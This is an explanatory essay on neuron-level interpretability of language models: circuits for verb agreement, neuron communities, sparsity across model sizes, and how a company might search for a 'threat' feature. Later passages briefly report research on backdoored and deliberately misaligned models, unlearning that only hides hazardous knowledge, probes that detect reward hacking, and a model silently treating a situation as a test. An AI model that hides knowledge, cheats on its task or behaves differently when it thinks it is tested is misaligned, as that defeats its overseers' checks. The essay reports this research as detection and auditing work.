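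Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labeling each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them work together. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

No outside group has yet published a direct check of the 90% estimate. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that deals mainly with how many neurons a model needs for each token, announced a labelling study on 28 November to test the estimate.

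Such a study will need a baseline as well as independent judges. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. They warn that interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. An AI agent that keeps trying descriptions until one fits a neuron could make the same mistake. The judges could also rate neurons from an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B, without knowing which model each neuron came from. Comparing the ratings would show how much of the 90% comes from the network and how much from the search for a description.

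## How much of a language model's behaviour can small sets of neurons explain?

A perfect label for every neuron would not explain a prediction, because each next token depends on many neurons together. One way to study how they work together is to pick a behaviour and look for the smallest set of neurons that can produce it. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has about 459,000 neurons. If a few hundred of them account for a behaviour, researchers can study those neurons directly, without training a dictionary first.

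### Faithfulness and completeness

Two measures show how well such a set, or circuit, accounts for a behaviour. Both use a number m that captures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" after the words "The parents". Arora and colleagues compare m in four versions of the model: the full model M, one with only the circuit C working, one with everything except the circuit working, and one with no neurons working (∅). A neuron that isn't working stays at its average activation, while the attention blocks keep running.

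faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the score for "are" exceeds the score for "is" by 5 in the full model, by 1 with every neuron disabled, by 4.6 with only the circuit working, and by 1.4 with only the circuit disabled. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

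Faithfulness alone can't show whether a circuit is missing something, because a network can contain duplicates. If two separate groups of neurons each produce the full lead of 5, each group has a faithfulness of 1. But removing one group leaves the lead at 5, so that group's completeness is also 1, which shows that a circuit containing only that group is missing something.

Both measures depend entirely on m, so a circuit that preserves the lead of "are" over "is" gets a perfect score even if a third word now outranks both.

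### 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested a language model on sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where it has to choose between "have" and "has". For each of four sentence types, they took 300 pairs of openings that differed in whether the noun the verb must agree with was singular or plural. They scored how much each neuron contributed to the choice, built circuits from the highest-scoring neurons and tested those circuits on 40 new pairs.

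Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLP block's output coordinates, the baseline that earlier studies had often used. A single neuron normally affects nearly all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, so a circuit may need thousands of output coordinates to capture one neuron's contribution.

The usual way of scoring neurons also put them at a disadvantage. Suppose a later step computes min(v, 1), and changing the noun from plural to singular lowers a neuron's activation v from 3 to 0, so the step's output falls by 1. At v = 3 a small change in v has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a simple gradient score misses the neuron. Integrated gradients, the standard method, averages the gradient over several points between 0 and 3 and multiplies it by the change in v. With ten points, the gradient is 1 at three of them and 0 at the rest, so the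 score is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, close to the true effect of 1. But the method is slow and gives noisy results in deep models.

Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one backward pass through the model. RelP treats some quantities as constants, such as the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation step. When two numbers are multiplied, it splits the credit between them. For example, in 2 × 3 = 6, setting either factor to zero removes all 6, so scoring each factor by the effect of removing it would give a total of 12. RelP halves each score, which brings the total back to 6.

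With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers count a neuron separately at each token, so there may be fewer than 200 different neurons. Neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE entries, even though the SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit, which nobody can interpret and which neurons don't have. The comparison used one published set of SAEs for Llama, though the researchers found further support in two Gemma models.

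A list of 200 neurons does not explain how they work together. When Arora and colleagues selected individual connections among 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The assistant-trained version of the same model provides a more complicated example. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons with high scores for this question and picked out 23 whose automated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An Anthropic study of a different model had found the same six using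 transcoders. The agreement is less surprising if many transcoder features are neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski reported.

Rescaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name a different state's capital. In most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

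These experiments are good evidence that the chosen neurons matter in the way their descriptions suggest. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of those traced, and the researchers chose them because they had clear descriptions. The other 234 may be harder to interpret.

### Searching without choosing a behaviour

Arora and colleagues decided in advance which behaviours to study, and people may choose ones that happen to have simple circuits. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues first looked for groups of neurons that often work together in Llama 3.1 8B, then examined what the groups do.

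They began with 10 million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely next token and scored every neuron at the last position:

score = |activation × gradient of the token's log probability|.

A neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.4, a rough estimate of how much the log probability would change without that neuron. The researchers kept the top five neurons in each layer. As a check, they ranked the neurons in one layer by their average score on addition problems, and the top 40 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons described earlier.

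Next they built a graph connecting neurons that appear together in the top lists unusually often. Raw counts would be misleading because two unrelated neurons that each appear on 1% of 10 million prompts will share about 1,000 prompts by chance. Two neurons that each appear on only 1,000 prompts should share almost none, so even five shared prompts are remarkable. They therefore measured how many standard deviations each count was above the count expected by chance, and kept connections that scored at least 8.

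A standard algorithm then divided the graph into groups, called communities. For each pair of neurons in a community, the algorithm adds the strength of their connection to the community's score and subtracts a fixed penalty, so a higher penalty gives smaller communities. No single setting suited every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues combined the results of six settings and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They treated 17 neurons as "always on" because these were among the most important on more than 20% of prompts.

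Neurons that often appear together need not do anything together, so the researchers tested each community on new prompts. They set neurons to zero at the last position and measured the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions. A community explains a set of layers on a given prompt if it passes three tests:

| Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|
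| The community | at least 0.7 |
| All except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |
| All except the community and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |

If the model was certain of its next token, a KL divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means it has fallen to 50%. The requirement in the middle row excludes layers that hardly matter for the prompt, because any community would seem sufficient there.

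Removing neurons is a weak test without the other two tests. *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that removing a small critical set of neurons makes a language model's performance collapse suddenly. The model needs these neurons for nearly everything it does, so their importance doesn't show that they represent any particular feature.

### Six neurons for "an"

One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Each neuron is in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, and those six layers contain 86,016 neurons in total. Shilov and colleagues tested the community on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", whether or not it had seemed important on them.

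Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial", which doesn't fit "an". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Removing all 86,006 other neurons, while keeping the six and four always-on ones, gave a median of only 0.053.

Removing everything in the six layers except the always-on neurons gave a median of 3.15. Surprisingly, removing only the six neurons did more damage. Perhaps the neurons left behind push towards words that don't fit. The six hardly mattered for some prompts. In a common expression such as "to give you an example", the model can predict the word from the phrase.

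The researchers then tested every subset of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with all other neurons in those layers off except the four always-on ones:

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
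| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can do most of the job alone, but the model performs almost as well without it when the other five are present. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. A community that copies names from earlier in a text is less redundant, and removing a single neuron from it raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Other communities have similarly specific jobs:

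| Job | Neurons | Example prompt | Top prediction before | Top prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Detect a plural -s | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are | leaders |
| Choose the ending of an ordinal number | 21 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd | th |

A community of two neurons in layer 29 makes the model less likely to write "fraction". Another, with 42 neurons, helps with multiplication, finding prime factors and converting kilometres to miles.

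### How many predictions do the communities explain?

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community explained at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. When each community was limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, the share for at least one layer was 6.7%.

These figures need a baseline because some groups will pass the test by chance. Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community the same size. The shuffled communities explained at least one layer on about 3% of prompts. One likely reason is that a single neuron can account for most of a layer's effect on some prompts, so any group containing it can explain that layer. This 3% is the baseline for the 10.3% figure, since a shuffled group would be much less likely to explain twelve layers at once.

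Even a prompt that counts as explained is only partly explained, because attention and the neurons in all other layers remain active. The explained behaviours are also mostly simple. A language model sorted the communities by what they do, and 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", while only 4% retrieve facts or compute something. Grammar accounts for 3% of communities but 15% of the explained prompts, because a few grammatical rules apply very often.

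The remaining 90% of prompts are not evidence that most behaviour needs large groups, because the method can miss small ones. It analyses only the last token, so it misses groups that work across several positions. At each setting it puts each neuron in only one community, although a neuron might take part in several. It also can't find behaviours that are too rare in the prompts.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

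Tigges and colleagues took a broader approach, and measured how many neurons a model needs for ordinary text. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many smaller MLP blocks, called experts, replace the single large block in a layer. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and selects a few of them. The output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x),

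where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight from the router. The weight is zero for every expert that the router didn't select, so the model doesn't have to run those experts at all. This makes large models cheaper to run.

In each layer, the selected experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, this is an increase of 0.058, so the correct token typically gets about 6% less probability.

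The 320 neurons are different for every token, so a model could rely on nearly all its neurons over a long text but on only a small share for any one token. This is sparsity in the neuroscientists' sense, and it doesn't show how many neurons each feature involves.

To find out what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later ones used it. They grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. When a neuron had several important modes, they were few enough to describe. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for "tornado".

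AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways. A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. A model could also use the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, and replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Finally, texts written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

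The simulation is the strongest test, because a vague description would give the wrong values on many tokens. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if few passages activate a neuron strongly, even a 5% error rate can produce more false alarms than hits, as with the monarch butterflies. Random passages are also easy to reject, so a description that only mentioned geography might pass this test for the Colorado neuron.

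These results mainly concern strong activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. This seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found most of the influence in the top and bottom 3% of activations. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as high, since 3% of a large dataset includes far more than the few top examples researchers usually read. The networks also differ, so both results could be right.

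### Larger models need more neurons

The sparsity result comes from one model. In a reply, inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000:

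| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs on every token alongside the experts the router selects. If we count the shared expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share kept to 12%.

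These numbers probably overstate how many neurons the models need, because both studies ranked neurons by activity, and a strongly active neuron can have little effect on the prediction. In one of Shilov and colleagues' comparisons, communities found from activations alone covered 2.7% of prompts, compared with 9.9% when the score also included the gradient. The test is also slightly stricter for larger models, because they usually have lower losses. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.

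Still, the 200 neurons for verb agreement are far fewer than the 105,000 to 170,000 that OLMo and Granite models of about the same size needed per token. Choosing between "is" and "are" requires one piece of grammatical information, while predicting ordinary text requires roughly correct probabilities for thousands of possible words, which can depend on topic, style, facts and grammar all at once. A small circuit for one choice is therefore weak evidence that the model's whole prediction has a small circuit.

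### Purer neurons or a good router?

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models might be unusually easy to interpret, which would make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a favourable test case. *The Expert Strikes Back* compared such models with dense ones using k-sparse probes for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code. Single-neuron probes often did nearly as well as larger probes in the mixture-of-experts models, but not in the dense ones. The difference was greater in models that use a smaller share of their experts. Size alone doesn't explain it, since OLMoE, which uses 1 billion parameters per token, did better than a dense OLMo model that uses all 7 billion.

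However, the method may exaggerate the difference. For each concept, the researchers collected equal numbers of tokens with and without it, but tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. Unless they rebalanced the classes, the task is very easy for an expert that receives mostly tokens with the concept. If 90% of its tokens have the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept is present gets an F1 score of 0.95. The researchers also reported the best result from all experts in all layers, which gives models with many experts more chances to get a high score by luck.

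The router can also make a neuron more selective than its weights alone would. Suppose a neuron's weights would make it respond to both closing brackets and recipes, but the router never sends recipes to its expert. In the running model, the neuron responds only to closing brackets. The router helps separate brackets from recipes, so the code for brackets isn't in the neuron alone.

inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, in the sense that their strongest activations fell on few different tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. The test then ignored the router's choices and sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups. Much of the apparent purity therefore came from sorting the tokens, and a generic sorting method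 did nearly as well as the trained router. The reply didn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may be different there.

*The Expert Strikes Back* suggests treating whole experts as the units of analysis. Some perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Experts could be convenient units for people to study, but each contains many neurons, so a feature that only a whole expert represents would have a non-local code.

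### Few neurons do not mean one feature each

A small circuit can still have a non-local code. In the two-neuron example from the first section, cats produce the activations (1, 1) and cars produce (1, −1). These two neurons can tell cats from cars, so the circuit could have perfect faithfulness and completeness, but neither neuron stands for "cat" or "car". A circuit of 200 neurons can mix features in far more ways, and neither faithfulness nor completeness detects the mixing.

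A neuron can also belong to many small circuits. If Llama 3.1 8B had 50,000 behaviours and each used 200 neurons, the average neuron would take part in 22 of them. We can't tell from studying one circuit whether a neuron's behaviours are related, as with the multiplication neurons that also convert kilometres to miles, or unrelated, as with the neuron that Shone and Dunlap found adding "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel.

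Some neurons respond to several kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into simpler subunits, describes three in a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Three examples from a very small model don't show how common such neurons are. But Tigges and colleagues don't claim that every neuron in their much larger model has a single meaning.

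A large circuit doesn't show that features are spread across many neurons either, because a model in which every feature had its own neuron could still need many neurons. If predicting a word depended on 1,000 separate features of the text, that model's circuit would contain at least 1,000 neurons. So the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs per token are not evidence that its features are non-local.

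## How should one search for an individual feature when its code is unknown?

One can search for a particular feature without settling how networks store features in general. For example, a company using Llama 3.1 8B might want to know whether the model represents that a text contains a threat of violence. This feature might have its own neuron, a pattern over several neurons, or no direction at all, and the company can't know which in advance. It can still start with the methods that take the least effort and use each result to choose what to try next.

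### Neurons, directions and dictionary entries

The MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B have 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons, or twice as many candidates if we count each sign separately. A computer can check them all, and researchers can share what they find because everyone who uses the model has the same neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to describe neurons and published its descriptions of every neuron in the assistant-trained version of this model. The descriptions were about as good as a human expert's by automated measures. The company could search them for "threat" before running any experiment, but the search might miss neurons that matter mainly through what they write, like the "John" neuron.

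The list of neurons is even short enough to run an experiment on each one. The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model called itself someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it called itself a smallpox virus. But the pushes were very large. Each added a vector between half and 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector at the same layer, so the reply doesn't show that the neuron represents viruses in ordinary text.

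Nobody can go through directions in the same way, because a layer has infinitely many. Even counting only nearly perpendicular directions, with cosines between −0.1 and 0.1, the bound given earlier allows at least 3.7 quadrillion in one layer of 14,336 neurons. Researchers therefore have to calculate a direction, usually from labelled examples. The Jacobian lens removes the need for examples when the concept is a single token. According to a 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, it provides a vector for each token in the vocabulary, so the company could look up "threat" directly. However, the lens is designed to find what a model could readily put into words, and a model might represent a threat in some other form.

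Like the set of neurons, a dictionary is a finite list, but its entries depend on its size and on the random start of its training. Many entries may also correspond to single neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained top-k transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of the layer's neurons had a match in a dictionary of 32,000 entries, and 93% had one in a dictionary of 256,000. Someone who starts with such a dictionary must therefore train it first and then search many of the same units as in a search over neurons.

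### How many neurons match by luck

Suppose the company writes ten texts with threats and ten without, and looks for a neuron that is more active on every threat than on any other text. If a neuron has nothing to do with threats, any ten of the twenty texts are equally likely to have its ten highest activations. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten texts from twenty, and only one choice consists of the ten threats. A neuron that is less active on every threat would look just as convincing, so the chance of a perfect match is 2/184,756. Across the whole model, the expected number of lucky matches is

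458,752 × 2/184,756 ≈ 5.

With twenty texts of each kind, the number of possible choices rises to about 138 billion, and practically no neuron will match by luck. Groups of neurons need more examples because there are so many groups. The table counts groups within one layer and adds up their activations with equal weights:

| Candidates | Number | Lucky matches, 10 texts of each kind | 20 of each | 30 of each |
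|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 458,752 | 5 | 0.000007 | practically 0 |
| Pairs | 3.3 billion | 36,000 | 0.05 | practically 0 |
| Groups of three | 15.7 trillion | 170 million | 230 | 0.0003 |

If the weights can vary too, a chance fit is more likely. A probe with a weight for every neuron in a layer can fit any labelling of sixty texts.

Real neurons rarely separate examples perfectly, and under a looser standard more irrelevant neurons pass by chance. With 100 texts of each kind, the best of 458,752 irrelevant neurons would still reach an AUC of about 0.69. Testing on new examples is an easy remedy. If the company tests the five neurons that passed by chance on ten new threats and ten new harmless texts, the probability that any of them passes again in the same direction is about 0.00003.

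New examples don't help if they have the same flaw as the old ones. If all the threats are short and angry while the other texts are long and calm, thousands of neurons may separate them by length or tone, and will do so again on every new set written the same way. The harmless texts should therefore include angry complaints, jokes between friends, news reports about threats and instructions such as "kill the process".

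### An order of work

Writing those examples forces the company to define what it means by a threat. It has to decide, for instance, whether to count a threat in a novel or one that someone quotes to report it. If two people label the same texts differently, the company should narrow the definition before it searches, or it won't know how to interpret a failed search.

The labels can describe either the text or what the model does with it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, looked for neurons behind refusals and labelled each request by the model's response. The researchers detected refusals with 17 standard phrases and had GPT-4o check the remaining answers for subtler ones. They then compared harmful requests that the model refused with safe requests that it answered. Because refusal and harmfulness always coincide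 in this comparison, a neuron that detects weapons could be mistaken for a refusal neuron. Adding harmful requests that the model answered and safe ones that it refused would help distinguish the two.

Once the examples are ready, it makes sense to test single neurons first, because this takes no training, covers the whole list, and makes a good result easy to inspect. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating positive and negative activations as separate units and keeping only about the 64 strongest activations in a layer. A high score isn't enough, though, because the best neurons in their word-pair test had an average AUC of 0.988 but almost always responded most strongly to something else. The company should therefore also run each promising neuron on ordinary text and read examples from its whole range of activations.

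If one neuron passes, the company can skip ahead to interventions. If it instead finds one neuron for ransom demands and another for threats in video games, "threat" was probably too broad, and it should search for the narrower features. If two or three neurons together do much better than any one of them, it should try slightly larger groups, using more examples so that the groups are less likely to do well by chance.

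A probe is worth training when small groups of neurons fail to detect the feature. The company should fit one on the neurons of each layer and another on the residual stream, and compare both with probes trained on control labels. A probe that clearly beats small groups suggests a code over many neurons, although part of its advantage may come from cancelling noise. If only the residual stream probe works, the MLP neurons may not carry the feature, for instance because attention heads copied it from another part of the text. If Linsefors is right to expect superposition only in the residual stream, this result should be common. If the probe fails on new kinds of text, the training examples probably contain an accidental pattern, which a more powerful probe would only fit more closely.

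The company can then use a dictionary to interpret the probe. If the probe's direction is close to entries for insults and weapons, the company may have trained a detector for hostile language, and it needs harmless texts that contain both. The company can also use the dictionary to find distinctions that nobody thought of, such as between conditional and unconditional threats. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise researchers to concentrate on entries that recur in a second training run and match what the block computes. They also advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many entries as the layer they replace. In practice, this rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

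Any candidate still has to be tested by intervention, because features with similar descriptions can have different effects. A May 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes ten groups of three to five such features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt when the researchers multiplied its activation by a negative number. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to be about blue, but on closer inspection at least one was more general. The researchers chose these groups to be difficult, so the results don't show that most plausible matches fail.

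If removing the candidate changes nothing, the company shouldn't discard it yet, since another neuron may take over its function. The study of safety neurons deals with this by repeating the search. It first screens neurons with a probe, then tests the best ones by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. A statistical correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among the neurons that pass. The researchers then ablate these neurons and search again, which can reveal the backups. If removing the candidate damages predictions on all kinds of text, the candidate is too general to count as a threat neuron. A candidate that passes these tests should be tested on one more set of texts, preferably from someone who had no part in the search.

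### What a failed search proves

Searching every neuron is a nearly conclusive test for a local code for threats. A neuron that separates threats from other texts almost perfectly would stand out with a few dozen examples of each, so not finding one is strong evidence that no MLP neuron encodes threats on its own. This conclusion holds only for the definition and the tokens that the company tested. A threat neuron might be active on the word "hurt" but inactive at the end of the sentence, where the company measured it.

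The same failure means very little if 100 neurons share the feature, because each would be a poor detector by itself. A failed probe is better evidence against such a code, if it had enough examples to learn from. The company can check this by training a second probe, with the same number of examples, on an about equally subtle feature that the model certainly represents. If that probe fails too, the company has learned only that it needs more data.

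A linear probe can also fail because the feature has no direction, as in Thorpe's highly distributed code. A nonlinear probe might then succeed, but a powerful one can work out the answer from other information in the activations, so its success is weaker evidence that the network had already worked it out. Failing to find a dictionary entry is the weakest evidence that a feature is absent, as the missing entries for London boroughs showed.

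We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose the company is 80% sure that the model represents threats. If it does, let the chances be 30% that one neuron carries the feature, 50% that a direction over many neurons does, and 20% that no single direction does. A neuron search that finds 95% of local codes and nothing else will miss the feature 71.5% of the time when it exists. After a failed search, the company should still be 74% sure that the model represents threats:

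0.8 × 0.715 / (0.8 × 0.715 + 0.2) ≈ 0.74.

If the search adds a probe, and the two methods together find 95% of all features that have a direction, a second failure lowers the probability that this feature has one to 49%. The inputs are invented, but the result is typical. Two competent searches can fail and still leave about an even chance that the feature has a direction.

The model's behaviour can be better evidence than either search. If the model reliably distinguishes real threats from jokes and quotations, it must contain the information needed to do so in some form, even if no method has found a unit for it.

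A search can fail even when the information is still in the model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) warns that unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, can change the geometry of the residual stream without removing the association, so a probe fitted beforehand could stop working. The paper therefore uses the Jacobian lens to check whether names that a model no longer mentions are still available in its middle layers, though it notes that nobody had designed or tested the lens for this purpose.

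Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by comparing neurons. They studied public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Unlearning that generalised well seemed to work like a backdoor, a learned response that certain inputs trigger. A company that tested such a model only by asking questions would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

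### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Shone and Dunlap mainly wanted to find out whether neurons are useful for safety work without additional training or labels. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons for a concept, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description and its readout from the Jacobian lens.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search but, unsurprisingly, usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Keyword search is easy to beat because it can't distinguish "I will kill you" from "kill the process". Similarity search, which looks for texts that resemble a description, is a more serious alternative because it also needs no labels. These results suggest using neurons while the company has only a description of threats and switching to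 a classifier once it has enough labelled examples.

When used as steering vectors, the neurons did about as well as trained methods. This makes sense if a neuron's output vector is a direction that the model already writes to and later layers already read, whereas a probe's weights are chosen only for reading. For an untrained method, this steering result is more impressive than the detection result.

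A fixed list of neurons also helps when a developer trains a model further. Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron in the new model with the same neuron in the original, which isn't possible with two dictionaries whose entries don't correspond. They tried this on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some had backdoors, some misbehaved broadly after narrow training on bad examples, and others had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Further training largely reused functions the neurons already had, which would explain why descriptions of the original neurons were still useful.

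Shabalin and Piotrowski combined a learned direction with neurons to look for distress in Gemma 3 27B. They adapted conversations in which the model faces impossible arithmetic puzzles and a user who firmly rejects its answers. Using a shortened version, they traced which neurons a steering vector for distress affected, then had Claude Haiku keep those that seemed to be about distress or apology. The vector narrowed the search, and they could then interpret individual neurons. Because Haiku selected neurons by how relevant they looked, the result doesn't show how much of the model's distress goes through these neurons.

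### Where learned tools did better

Few methods outperform probes when someone can label the behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on its task. The researchers trained probes to detect this signal while a model is running. Several of them also worked on Goodfire's case for neurons, so one can evidently prefer neurons for understanding a network and still use probes to monitor it.

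Dictionaries have a more mixed record. They isolated common word pairs and the colour red better than single neurons did. But *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of steering language models and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

A newer kind of learned tool produces sentences instead of a list of directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Nobody has to name a feature in advance, and the company could check whether the descriptions mention threats. AI agents with this tool outperformed the baselines in a test of working out how someone had deliberately misaligned a model. The tool also revealed cases where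 Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without its output mentioning this.

However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than accurate explanation, so the two copies could in principle learn wording that rebuilds the vector well but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and the company would have to check a description that mentions a threat in the same way.

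### Start with the network or with learned features?

Cammarata advises researchers to study the network's own neurons and circuits first, rather than start from a list of hypothesised features and design ever more sophisticated ways to extract them, usually while ignoring the original network. His advice doesn't quite fit the company's problem, because a search for threats already starts from a hypothesised feature. But it does suggest what to do if the best neuron responds to threats, ultimatums and final warnings from a bank. The company could ask whether the network uses the category "demands with consequences", instead of trying to separate the neuron's response to threats from its other responses.

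There are also good reasons to keep to learned features. A neuron's own category may be of no use to someone who only has to detect threats. Shabalin and Piotrowski think transcoders may have an advantage for very specific features and for early layers, though they doubt that most other transcoder entries reflect the network's computation. That doubt matters most to someone who wants to explain how the model works, because a detector can be useful even if it combines neurons in a way the network never does.

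Two large interpretability teams have moved towards choosing methods by their practical results. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring its progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from decomposing whole models into components. One of his reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less and monitoring their activations becomes more urgent. For such monitoring, a team with thousands of labelled examples should probably train a probe, even if it believes that neurons are the network's real units. A team with only a written description of a rare danger can already search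 the neurons and use the results to collect its first examples.
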